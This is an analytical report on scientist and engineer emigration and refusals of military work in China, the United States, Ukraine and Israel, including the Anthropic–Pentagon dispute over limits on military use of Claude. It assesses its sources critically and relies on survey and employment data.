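Xie's team also surveyed 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent in 2021–22 and found that 61% had considered leaving the country and 72% did not feel safe as researchers. Kwan attributes the survey to the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group, so it probably attracted people who were worried about the investigations. It also measured how many had considered leaving, not how many left. In a poll by the journal *Nature* in March 2025, about 75% of more than 1,600 US-based scientists of all backgrounds said they were considering leaving. In Xie's survey, 45% of scientists with federal grants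 wanted to avoid applying again, mostly because they feared prosecution for a mistake on a form. That finding may matter more for American research, including military research.

Visa rules affect people at an earlier stage. In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support the Chinese military, and President Biden kept the ban. The State Department refused nearly 2,000 visas under it in the 2021 fiscal year. The ban covers graduates of universities such as Beihang in Beijing, which trains many of China's aerospace engineers. It may keep some useful knowledge out of Chinese weapons programmes. But a Beihang graduate who is refused a visa will probably stay in China, where missile and aircraft companies are eager to hire. Western visa refusals similarly leave Iranian engineers close to the Revolutionary Guards.

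Later measures have been broader and less predictable. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of some Chinese students, including those in critical fields. The administration then backed down during trade talks, and President Trump said the country would admit 600,000 Chinese students, according to Migration Information Source's *Amid Declining U.S. Enrollment, Many Chinese Students Cite Negative Experiences*. The number of Chinese students in America had already fallen from 373,000 in 2019–20 to 277,000 in 2023–24. In September 2025 the government added a $100,000 fee for new skilled-worker visas.

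Established scientists are also leaving the United States. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) counts more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists who left American posts for jobs in China in the first eight months of 2026. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the magazine that Silicon Valley often pays two or three times as much as Chinese technology companies, but that many Chinese employees in America feel shut out of senior positions. She also said returnees have to accept political constraints and some lose foreign collaborators.

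### China's controls on travel

China restricts the movement of people it considers valuable. Its exit and entry law lets officials cite national security to stop citizens from leaving, and many state employees must hand their passports to their employers. Since the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, similar controls have reached private AI companies. In March 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that the company's parent was holding their passports. Around the same time, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that American authorities might detain an executive as a bargaining chip.

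The controls can affect a whole company. Manus, a maker of AI agents founded by Chinese engineers, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion. The Chinese government opened a review of the sale, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of the founders from leaving China during the review. Chinese founders can therefore no longer count on moving a company abroad the way Yandex's parent did when it became Nebius.

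Nobody has published data on how many AI researchers these controls stop. The controls could also discourage researchers abroad from returning, if taking a job in China means giving up a passport. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese graduates of American universities face longer and more difficult security screening when they apply for jobs in China. The screening probably keeps some of them out of military work.

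### Qian Xuesen and the missile programme

Qian Xuesen, the most famous Chinese weapons scientist to return from America, left after the US government accused him of being a Communist. He had arrived in the United States in 1935, studied at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the US military sent him to Germany to question rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun.

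In June 1950 US authorities withdrew Qian's security clearance because they believed he had joined the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. He decided to go back to China, but customs officers seized his luggage and immigration officers held him for two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation but kept him in the country under surveillance for five years so that his knowledge would go out of date. It let him go in September 1955, during talks with China over captured American airmen. Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the navy, called the government's treatment of Qian "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

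China put Qian in charge of its new missile research academy in 1956. Few of his staff had seen a missile, and he taught many of them himself. The Soviet Union supplied R-2 missiles and sent engineers to help China copy them, then withdrew the engineers in 1960. China launched its copy that November. The first missile China designed itself crashed in a 1962 test but flew successfully in 1964. An improved version carried a live nuclear warhead to its target in October 1966.

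Kwan credits Qian with rapidly giving China operational ballistic missiles. The Soviet missiles, the thousands of engineers and the government's willingness to spend scarce money on the project mattered too, and China would probably have built missiles without him, though later. Qian's departure hardly hurt American missile programmes, because the United States had von Braun and a huge aerospace industry. China gained much more than the United States lost, because almost nobody there had his experience.

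Qian was unusual in being forced to leave. In 1999 China honoured 23 scientists for their work on the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the first satellite, and many of them had studied or done research abroad. Deng Jiaxian earned a physics doctorate in Indiana, chose to return home in 1950, and led the theoretical design of both bombs. Kwan notes that admiration for these scientists is still one reason researchers return.

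### Scientists from Los Alamos

The main evidence on more recent returns from an American weapons laboratory is *The Los Alamos Club*, a 2022 report by the intelligence company Strider Technologies. Strider counted 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Of these, 15 had been permanent staff, and China's talent programmes, which offer money and posts to scientists abroad, had recruited 13 of the 15. Strider says that at least one had held a high-level security clearance, and that the returnees contributed to Chinese work on hypersonic missiles, warheads that penetrate deep underground, quieter submarines and drones.

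Strider sells information about such risks to companies and governments, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to them. It compiled the count from public sources such as publications and Chinese biographies, and outsiders have not checked the full list. The count averages about five people a year at a laboratory with many thousands of employees. Most of the 162 were visiting researchers or postdocs, who normally do unclassified work. Strider does not say how many Chinese scientists worked at Los Alamos and stayed in America, so a return rate cannot be calculated from its report. Strider did not accuse the group as a whole of stealing secrets.

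The 15 former staff members matter more than the total, because permanent staff learn the kind of unpublished know-how that made Soviet specialists valuable abroad. In 2019 the US Energy Department, which owns Los Alamos, banned its staff from joining talent programmes run by China and some other countries.

### How military work reaches universities and private companies

Returnees to China can do military work without joining a weapons bureau, because the government's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages the armed forces to use civilian technology and encourages companies to bid for defence contracts. Seven universities that specialise in military engineering, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, are at the centre of the system. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, estimated in 2019 that more than 10,000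 of their graduates join the defence research sector each year. This was just under 30% of the graduates who found jobs, so most graduates went elsewhere.

Ordinary universities in China obtain security licences, set up defence laboratories and take military grants. A professor who returned to teach robotics may therefore have a colleague who works on torpedoes, or may be offered work applying the same control software to them.

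Private companies bid on tenders, many of which the People's Liberation Army publishes online. In 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University examined about 2,900 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, which went to more than 1,500 organisations. State-owned defence groups were among the biggest winners, but many of the others were young companies with no declared state ownership. The public notices leave out the most secret work, so they are better evidence of how widely the army buys than of how it builds its best weapons.

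DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so a Chinese military institute can download and adapt one without the company's help or permission. In October 2025 Reuters reported that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a self-driving military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's model. An engineer at DeepSeek who objected to this could resign, but the army would still have the model. The same applies to engineers abroad, since Chinese military researchers earlier built a tool on Meta's Llama.

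### Chips and talent

A shortage of chips currently limits Chinese AI more than a shortage of people does. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the rules several times and smugglers get around some of them. Liang said in a 2024 interview that the chip bans were a problem for DeepSeek but money had never been one. In its December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek said the model has less world knowledge than the best closed models because it was trained with less computing power.

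Skilled engineers can make up for part of this shortage. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US rules. By the companies' own figures, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about eleven times as many chip-hours, and V3 matched or beat it on most tests. Reports that V3 cost only $6 million are misleading because they cover just the final training run. Zegart and Johnston cite estimates closer to half a billion dollars for the true computing costs.

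The advantage from better methods does not last long, however, because DeepSeek publishes them. An American company can read the paper and apply the same methods to ten times as many chips, while DeepSeek cannot get more chips as easily.

Ten more researchers as good as Yang Zhilin would help China, but they would have to share its laboratories' existing computing power. Those laboratories already have the people to use as many chips as they want, but they cannot buy that many. Russia and Iran lack both the people and the chips. Military AI needs much less computing power than frontier models do, as Russia's drones show, so the chip shortage probably limits China's chatbots more than its weapons.

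Talent may decide whether China still has a chip shortage in ten or twenty years. Richard Chang, who was born in Nanjing and grew up in Taiwan, worked at Texas Instruments before he founded SMIC, now China's largest contract chipmaker, in Shanghai in 2000. Returnees and other foreign-trained engineers went on to run much of the industry. When the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, it also barred American citizens and green card holders from helping to make advanced chips in China without a licence. The Wall Street Journal found 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, many of whom had to choose between keeping their job and keeping their citizenship.

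The chipmaking machine that is hardest to replace uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the smallest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it has never delivered one to China. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Dutch government had licensed a sale to a Chinese customer in 2018 but let the licence lapse after American lobbying. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype. Recruiters had offered large signing bonuses, and some of the engineers worked under false names. The prototype could produce the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

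## Ukraine and Israel: skilled emigration during war

In Ukraine and Israel, unlike in Russia, many engineers support their country's war effort, and some have moved into weapons work to help it. Both countries have still lost skilled people, Ukraine since February 2022 and Israel since 2023. Ukraine forbids most men of military age to leave and Israel has no comparable ban, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much an exit ban matters.

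### Ukraine's exit ban

When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine declared martial law and barred men aged 18 to 60 from leaving, with government exceptions listed in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows travel abroad for men under 22*. Women could still leave. The army drafts only men aged 25 and over (27 and over for the first two years), but the ban began at 18. As a result, many boys left shortly before turning 18, according to DW.

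In August 2025 the government relaxed the ban, allowing men aged 18 to 22 to cross the border unless they hold certain public offices (Interfax-Ukraine, *Cabinet publishes resolution regarding travel abroad for men*, 2025). Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko said the aim was for Ukrainians to keep their ties with the country.

The new rule could work against that aim for some students. A man who goes abroad at 20 can visit home and leave again until he turns 23, but after that he might not be able to leave Ukraine if he visits. If he finishes a foreign engineering degree at 24, he has a strong reason not to come back. In October 2026 a petition asked the government to include men of 23 and 24, as Позняковская (2026) reported in *Выезд за границу для мужчин до 24 лет* ("Travel abroad for men under 24"). Hardly anyone is an experienced engineer at 22, so any harm to the arms industry will come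 later, when companies need the graduates who stayed abroad.

### How many scientists left

Estimates of the share of Ukrainian scientists who left after the full-scale invasion range from 5% to 19%, according to *Conflict-induced emigration of scientists from Ukraine to internal and international destinations* by Zaslavsky and Akbaritabar. The higher figure comes from a survey of about 2,500 scientists by Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues. They found that the emigrants included many of the most active researchers, often on insecure contracts abroad, and that about 15% of those who stayed had given up research.

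Scientists also moved within Ukraine, which was a loss to the regions they left but not to the country. Zaslavsky and Akbaritabar found that Luhansk and Donetsk, where fighting began in 2014, lost up to 10% of their scholars over the next three years according to Scopus data, but 6% according to OpenAlex.

The largest study of the scientists who left is *Frontlines and faultlines*, by Yang Ding of the University of Edinburgh. It uses OpenAlex records from 2000 to 2023 for 210,765 scholars in Ukraine and 887,624 in Russia. Ding considered people who had published from their home country before 2014 and published again in 2014 or later. Ding classed them as "departed" if their papers from 2014 onwards list only foreign institutions, and as "stayed active" if those papers list only institutions at home.

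Taken literally, this definition leaves out many of the people who matter most. A physicist who published from Kharkiv in 2018 and from Berlin in 2023 has both Ukrainian and foreign addresses after 2014, so she belongs to neither group. Ding also describes a second rule, which records a move once a scholar has cut every link to institutions at home. That rule would include her, but it is unclear how the two rules fit together.

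Ding then used an interrupted time series. This method fits a trend to the years before an event and measures how far later years depart from it:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T_t + \beta_2 L_{1t} + \beta_3 P_{1t} + \beta_4 L_{2t} + \beta_5 P_{2t} + \varepsilon_t$$

$Y_t$ is the number of scholars who left in year *t*, and $T_t$ counts the years from 2000. $L_{1t}$ is 1 from 2014 onwards and $L_{2t}$ is 1 from 2022 onwards, so $\beta_2$ and $\beta_4$ measure jumps. $P_{1t}$ and $P_{2t}$ count the years since each event, starting at 1 in the year of the event, so $\beta_3$ and $\beta_5$ measure changes in the yearly trend. $\varepsilon_t$ is the error.

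| Estimated change in departures | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in 2014 | −581 (not significant) | −822 (not significant) |
| Change in yearly trend after 2014 | +355 | +697 |
| Jump in 2022 | +1,120 | +3,294 |
| Change in yearly trend after 2022 | +2,909 | +2,929 |

The direction of these results is believable, since departures rose gradually after 2014 and sharply after 2022, but their size is not. The data end in 2023, so the model estimates both a jump and a new trend from only two years, and a straight line fits any two points exactly.

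The estimates also conflict with the study's own counts. For Ukraine, the model implies 1,120 + 2 × 2,909 = 6,938 departures above the earlier trend in 2023, but Ding counted just over 1,600 departures in total that year. For Russia, the model implies about 9,150 extra departures, but the count is just over 5,500.

Ding argues that the war hurt Ukrainian science far more than Russian science, because the two yearly trends are almost equal and Ukraine has many fewer scholars. The counts are weaker evidence for this, since about 0.8% of the Ukrainian scholars in the data and 0.6% of the Russian ones left in 2023. Both shares are probably too low, because they exclude scholars who moved abroad but kept a post at home. This may also explain much of the gap between Ding's count and the surveys, since many Ukrainian refugees kept their university jobs.

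### What happened to research in Ukraine

Ukraine lost more research from people who stopped publishing than from people who moved. Between 2021 and 2023, the number of scholars publishing from inside the country fell by 13,000, about eight times the number who left in 2023. Some of those who stopped had probably joined the army, lost their laboratory or taken other work. Others had retired, and Ding's sample includes no scholars who began publishing after 2013 to replace them. Russia's number fell by over 60,000, a similar drop relative to the size of its science, although few Russian laboratories came under fire. Missing records for the newest papers therefore probably explain part of both falls.

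Money and equipment also ran short. Ding cites a 38.5% fall in Ukraine's research spending by 2022. Scholars who stayed published less on nuclear structure and low-energy electrons and more on economic recovery, farming and education. Emigrants published more in particle physics, where large international teams share equipment. They published less on superconductors, thin films and several areas of medicine, probably because they had lost their samples, instruments or patients.

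Many of the emigrants also lost seniority. In most of the main host countries, Ukrainian scholars increasingly appeared in the middle of author lists, the usual place for contributors who did not lead the project. In small research systems such as Slovenia's and Armenia's, they became lead authors more quickly. Russian emigrants lost leading positions almost everywhere.

None of this measures Ukraine's military research, most of which is secret. A materials scientist who stopped publishing in 2022 might be driving an ambulance or designing a warhead casing, and their OpenAlex record would look the same in either case.

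### Reserved workers

Ukrainian employers can keep some staff out of the army through a system called reservation. A ministry designates the company as critically important, and the company then submits the names of employees liable for service.

Defence companies have the best terms for reserving workers from mobilisation. Since January 2024 they have been able to reserve workers of any age, rank or military speciality, with no limit on numbers, according to the Vinnytsia Regional Military Administration (2024). The government later extended critical status to companies that develop military technology under a Defence Ministry contract but without public money. These companies cannot reserve more people than the contract specifies, according to the accounting firm EY. Companies crucial to defence can also reserve men with incomplete military records for up to 45 days, according to 112.ua.

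A Ukrainian engineer's protection from the draft depends on his employer's designation as critically important, much as a Russian IT worker's deferment depends on his employer's accreditation. The Defence Ministry reviewed these designations in 2026. *86% of defence industry enterprises confirmed their status as critically important* (2026) reports that 14% of defence industry enterprises had not confirmed their status by 1 September, although they could apply again with a full set of documents.

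In 2026 Ukraine had more than 1.3 million reserved workers, who are exempt from mobilization, and about 5% of them, or roughly 65,000, worked in IT, according to Ukrinform's *Over 1.3M workers currently exempted from mobilization in Ukraine*. In a salary survey of 7,187 IT specialists in Ukraine by the developer website DOU, the reserved share had risen from 13% to 17% in six months, razomua.media reported in *17% of Ukraine’s IT specialists have mobilization exemptions*. Another 39% had no reservation, and 5% had a reservation or deferment through a second job. The rest mostly had other deferments or were not liable for service.

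A civilian programmer who wants to avoid being sent to the front has good reason to look for work at a drone company. Nine out of ten vacancies in the defence industry offer reservation from mobilisation, compared with 12% in the wider job market, according to LB.ua's *74% of defence companies grow by at least 25% in a year* (2026). Pay is not the attraction, since the median salary in June 2026 was $2,500 a month in defence technology and $2,700 in IT generally, according to dev.ua's *Defense pays less than IT, but not where you think* (2026).

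### From civilian software to drones

At the start of the invasion, Ukraine's state arms factories barely functioned, an industry representative said at a forum in Kharkiv, according to Gwara Media (2026). Volunteers and small workshops began making weapons instead, and the Kyiv Independent describes IT engineers who built crude drones at home. Many of these workshops became companies, and the representative said private firms now make over 70% of the weapons the army needs. Savchii and Schönborn (2026), in *Ukraine's Defense Tech Industry*, tracked the growth:

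| Year | Defence technology companies | Drones produced |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 10 | 2,000 |
| 2023 | 500 | 600,000 |
| 2024 | 1,100 | 2,200,000 |
| 2025 | 1,500 | 4,000,000 |

These figures are rough, because the institute behind them promotes cooperation between Ukraine's arms industry and its allies, and manufacturers keep much of their data secret. Company registrations also rose, on a smaller scale. The Warsaw research centre OSW (2025) counted 41 new aircraft makers in 2022 and 183 in 2024, with drones accounting for nearly all of the growth.

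A few thousand people can make a large number of drones. Ukraine's ten largest drone makers by revenue in 2024 had about 3,200 employees in total, according to Savchii and Schönborn. TAF Industries, which makes small attack drones, had $130 million in revenue and 71 employees, though these figures may leave out contractors at some companies. Ukrainian drone makers also rely on foreign suppliers for much of the difficult engineering, with only 12% of their motors and 14% of their thermal cameras coming from Ukrainian suppliers. Ukraine could therefore lose tens of thousands of programmers to Poland and Germany and still have enough people to staff the industry.

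The companies complain mostly of shortages in particular skills. In a survey of 27 manufacturers by an industry association and a recruitment company, reported by LB.ua, all planned to hire more people, and nearly half had at least doubled in size in a year. Half said design and electronics engineers were the hardest to find. DOU listed 6,523 defence vacancies in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. But according to razomua.media's *In Six Months — More Job Openings Than Throughout 2025* (2026), applicants were most active in fields that already had too many specialists. A web developer can learn to write a drone's control software in months, but designing a radio that works through jamming usually takes years of experience.

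Emigration is one cause of these shortages. Tymofiy Yurkov of Contra Drone, which makes electronic defences against drones, told LB.ua (2026) that it was now easier to train a strong engineer than to find one, because some had left, some worked for foreign companies, and other Ukrainian firms had hired the rest. The head of an industry group told Hromadske that many people had left and many had died. Ukraine would have had fewer young engineers in any case, since births fell from 657,000 in 1990 to 376,000 in 2001. Money limits production too. In the survey of 27 manufacturers, 56% said they needed more engineers, and the same share said they needed more predictable orders.

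The effects of the exit ban are hard to separate from those of patriotism. One manufacturer in the survey said that in 2023 "it was about idea and mission", while people now came mainly for the reservation, which exempts them from the draft. This suggests that people joined the first companies out of conviction and later ones to avoid the draft. Neither motive helped basic research as much. The army used up drones every day, while the government could put off paying for a new physics laboratory, so money and people went to drones first.

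### Israeli technology workers who left

Between October 2023 and July 2024, 8,300 technology workers, or 2.1% of the technology workforce, left Israel for at least a year, according to the country's main official count (Israel Innovation Authority, *2025 High-Tech Employment*, 2025). The total includes people who would have moved abroad in peacetime and does not subtract those who came back, so it does not measure how many people the war drove out.

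A later release, Israel Innovation Authority's *More than 400,000 Employees in Israeli High-Tech in 2025*, gives monthly figures, which make the war's effect easier to see:

| Period | Long-term departures per month |
|---|---|
| July–August 2022 | 610 |
| July–August 2023 | 867 |
| July–August 2024 | 944 |
| October 2022 | 407 |
| October 2023 | 1,207 |
| October 2024 | 434 |

A long-term departure here means at least three consecutive months away and at least nine months away in total over a year. The Authority identified technology workers by their occupation in the 2022 census, so it misses people who entered the industry later. It describes the rise from 2023 to 2024 as 14%, but its own figures give 9%.

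The latest update, from May 2026, suggests that departures have slowed. The number of technology workers who left for three months or more fell from 7,772 in January 2024 to 5,232 in November 2025. Only a small share of these trips become long-term moves. Assuming that this share had not changed, the Authority estimated that long-term departures fell in 2025 but stayed above the pre-war level.

Emigration from Israel, counting all occupations, has not slowed much. Globes' *Emigration from Israel remains at peak levels* (2026) reports a Tel Aviv University study that counted 90,922 people who left for three months or more in 2025, compared with 91,499 in 2024 and about 60,000 a year in the 2010s. The lead author, Itai Ater, heads Economists for Israeli Democracy (Israel Hayom, 2026), but the numbers come from the government's statistics bureau.

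The people who leave are also richer and older than before. A Tax Authority study of 2015–24 found that the yearly emigration rate of people in their forties rose from about 0.4% to 0.7%, according to Ynet (2026). The number of technology workers leaving rose by about 150%, according to i24NEWS, although the industry was also growing for most of that period.

### Security, politics and the war

Official counts do not record why technology workers left, so the timing of their departures is the best evidence. The 42% rise between the summers of 2022 and 2023 came before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and followed the government's plan to weaken the courts, which many technology workers protested against. In October 2023 departures were nearly three times as high as a year earlier, and most of those who left were probably afraid for their families. By October 2024 the monthly number was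 almost back to normal, although Israel was still at war.

Opposition to the war itself is much harder to find in the data. Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper hostile to Israel's conduct in Gaza, attributes relocation requests to this motive in its headline *More tech staff in Israel seek relocation abroad over Gaza atrocities*, but staff who ask for a transfer may equally be worried about rockets or months of reserve duty. Some of the emigrating engineers surely object to the war, but nobody has counted them.

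Some technology workers move for ordinary business reasons. i24NEWS's *Israeli high-tech faces mounting brain drain amid AI disruption and war strain* (2026) also attributes the brain drain to AI and a strong shekel, which makes Israeli salaries expensive for companies that earn dollars. According to Innovation Authority data, the share of private Israeli technology companies' staff based in Israel fell slowly from 69% in 2019 to 62% by March 2026, and the decline began well before the war.

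### Israel's defence firms kept growing

There is no published measure of how many engineers Israel's defence companies have lost to emigration, but employment figures suggest any loss was small compared with their hiring. Israel's technology workforce grew 2.3% in 2025 to 400,000. Software companies shrank slightly, while hardware manufacturers grew 8.9% to 119,000 employees. Research and development jobs fell 3.5% in software and rose 11.9% to 25,000 in hardware. The hardware category includes civilian products such as chips, but the business site CTech, citing a separate industry study, also reported that employment grew particularly in the defence industry.

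Israel kept weapons production going during the war without closing its border to men of military age, so an exit ban is not always necessary. But Israel had advantages that Ukraine lacked, including large, established arms companies and American military aid. Hardware research jobs grew by only about 2,700, and some of the people who filled the new jobs may have come from software companies that were cutting staff. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the growth came from a wish to help the war effort and how much from a need for work.

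Ater told Globes that there was "still no danger to Israel's strength", but he feared that more doctors, academics and technology workers no longer saw the country as their home. Figures for people who left in 2025 and stayed away for a full year will not be available until 2027.

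## United States: engineers who refused military contracts

Engineers in the United States risk less by refusing military work than engineers in the other countries do. The United States has no draft or exit ban, and an experienced programmer who leaves one large technology company can usually find well-paid work at another. Omid Kokabee said he went to prison in Iran for refusing military projects, whereas an American who refuses one mostly risks a job and the company shares that come with it. Foreigners on an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled workers, risk more because they normally have 60 days after losing a job to find another employer or leave the country.

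The main disputes since 2018 ended as follows:

| Dispute | What the refusers lost | What the employer did | Did the armed forces get the service elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018: AI for US drone video | About a dozen people gave up their jobs | Let the contract lapse | Yes, from Amazon, Microsoft and later Palantir |
| Google, 2024: cloud services for Israel | About 50 people lost their jobs | Kept the contract | No need |
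| Microsoft, 2024–25: cloud services for Israel | At least seven people lost their jobs | Cut off some services to one intelligence unit | The unit reportedly planned to move to Amazon |
| Anthropic, 2026: limits on US military use | The company lost its government contracts and other business | Kept its limits | Yes, from OpenAI, Google and xAI |
| Google, 2026: classified US military use | A few people gave up their jobs | Signed the contract | No need |

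### Project Maven

The Defence Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google joined that September as a subcontractor. Its engineers helped train image-recognition software on frames in which people had marked vehicles and other objects. The software searched new footage and flagged objects for an analyst to check. Google said the software was for "non-offensive uses only", but commanders could use what the analysts found to choose targets.

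News of the project spread inside Google in February 2018. In an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, employees wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war", according to Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter*. They asked him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. Fortune (2018) cited over 3,000 signatures in April, and later counts were around 4,000, nearly 5% of the workforce. About a dozen employees resigned in May. One of them said they "could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google", according to Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018).

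Google replied that it was only providing open-source software, which the military could have used without paying Google or asking for its help (Silicon Republic's *Google staff resign in protest of continuing military collaboration*). But the Pentagon was also paying for people who could make the software work on blurry aerial footage, so losing engineers could have slowed the project more than if Google had provided only the software.

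On 1 June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles that included a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. He added that Google would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

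The protesters got most of what they wanted, at little cost to Google. The contract was reportedly worth $15 million or more, while Google's parent, Alphabet, had annual revenue of about $111 billion, although internal emails described hopes of much more. The Pentagon also lost little, because Google's engineers kept working for another nine months and Amazon and Microsoft then took over the drone analysis (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). The software company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence.

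### How Google returned to defence work

Google had never promised to refuse all military contracts. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion, and it later supplied its Gemini models to a system for the Pentagon's 3 million personnel, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and a colleague wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Management could remove the pledge because it was a company policy, not a contract with staff.

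Employees had also become less able to resist. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) interviewed Laura Nolan, an engineer with the same surname who had resigned over Maven. She said that Google learned from Maven to restrict internal communication, and that it closed many of its mailing lists and its internal social network. Layoffs had also made engineers easier to ignore. Alphabet announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023 alone.

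### Dismissals over contracts with Israel

The employees who signed the Maven letter kept their jobs. Google dealt more harshly with protests against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021 under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024 employees occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and California, and police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and others the following week. The protest group No Tech for Apartheid said Google had dismissed about 50 people in total, including some who had only been nearby. Google said it had confirmed that all of them had taken part in the disruption. It kept the contract, which it said did not involve highly sensitive or classified military work.

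Microsoft dismissed at least seven employees over similar protests. Two had organised a vigil for Palestinians in October 2024, and one interrupted the company's 50th anniversary event in April 2025. Microsoft dismissed four more after protests at its headquarters that August, which included a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith.

Both companies said they were punishing disruption, not opinions. That is consistent with the Maven letter's outcome, but employees now know they could lose their jobs if they do more than sign letters.

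Microsoft partly changed course. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had cut off the services involved. Smith credited the Guardian's reporting, so the protests were probably not the main cause, though they kept attention on the contract. Microsoft kept selling other services to the Israeli military. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the recordings within days of the first report and planned to store them with Amazon.

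### Anthropic and the Defence Department

In 2026 a whole company, Anthropic, refused the US military's terms. Anthropic had made its Claude models available on classified government networks since June 2024 and signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The military used Claude for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, but Anthropic's contracts prohibited two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

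Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its main dates from the later court opinion, reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign firms, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

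In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said it took its position because current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and because mass surveillance of Americans violated fundamental rights. It also said that, as far as it knew, its exceptions for these two uses had not affected any government mission.

The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on software whose maker decided which lawful missions it would support. It also feared that a model with too many restrictions might stop working in the middle of an operation. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted this argument by two votes to one on 25 September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The judges were considering what might go wrong in future, so their reasoning does not conflict with Anthropic's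 claim about past missions.

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic also had a case in San Francisco, which it won. In August Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views, and she blocked Hegseth's order forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The dispute is not over. In October, Vincent (2026) reported on the news site DefenseScoop that 17 former officials had asked the Washington court to reconsider, arguing that its ruling threatened every defence contractor.

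Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, far more than the $200 million contract. It could bear the loss, and in September it was still preparing to go public. A small supplier that depended on Pentagon contracts might not have survived the same treatment.

The military replaced Claude in about seven months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the Palantir work had moved months earlier. He said that users of Palantir's Maven system preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael is a party to the dispute, so his praise for the replacements is weak evidence. But the BBC confirmed on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, about a month after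 the original deadline.

Amodei (2026), *Where things stand with the Department of War*, offered the military continued use of Claude at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, until it could switch, so that soldiers would not lose the tools during major combat operations. Anthropic was trying to prevent two uses of its models and did not aim to weaken the armed forces.

### The employees at OpenAI and Google

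Hours after the talks with Anthropic collapsed, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Employees at OpenAI and Google had already begun to sign an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their companies to refuse the same two uses. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February, and Nolan reported nearly 900 by 10 March. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that almost 400 of the first 450 signatures came from Google. More than 30 employees of the two companies also supported Anthropic in a court filing.

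Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned over the deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they got. Customers also boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The company changed some terms but kept the contract.

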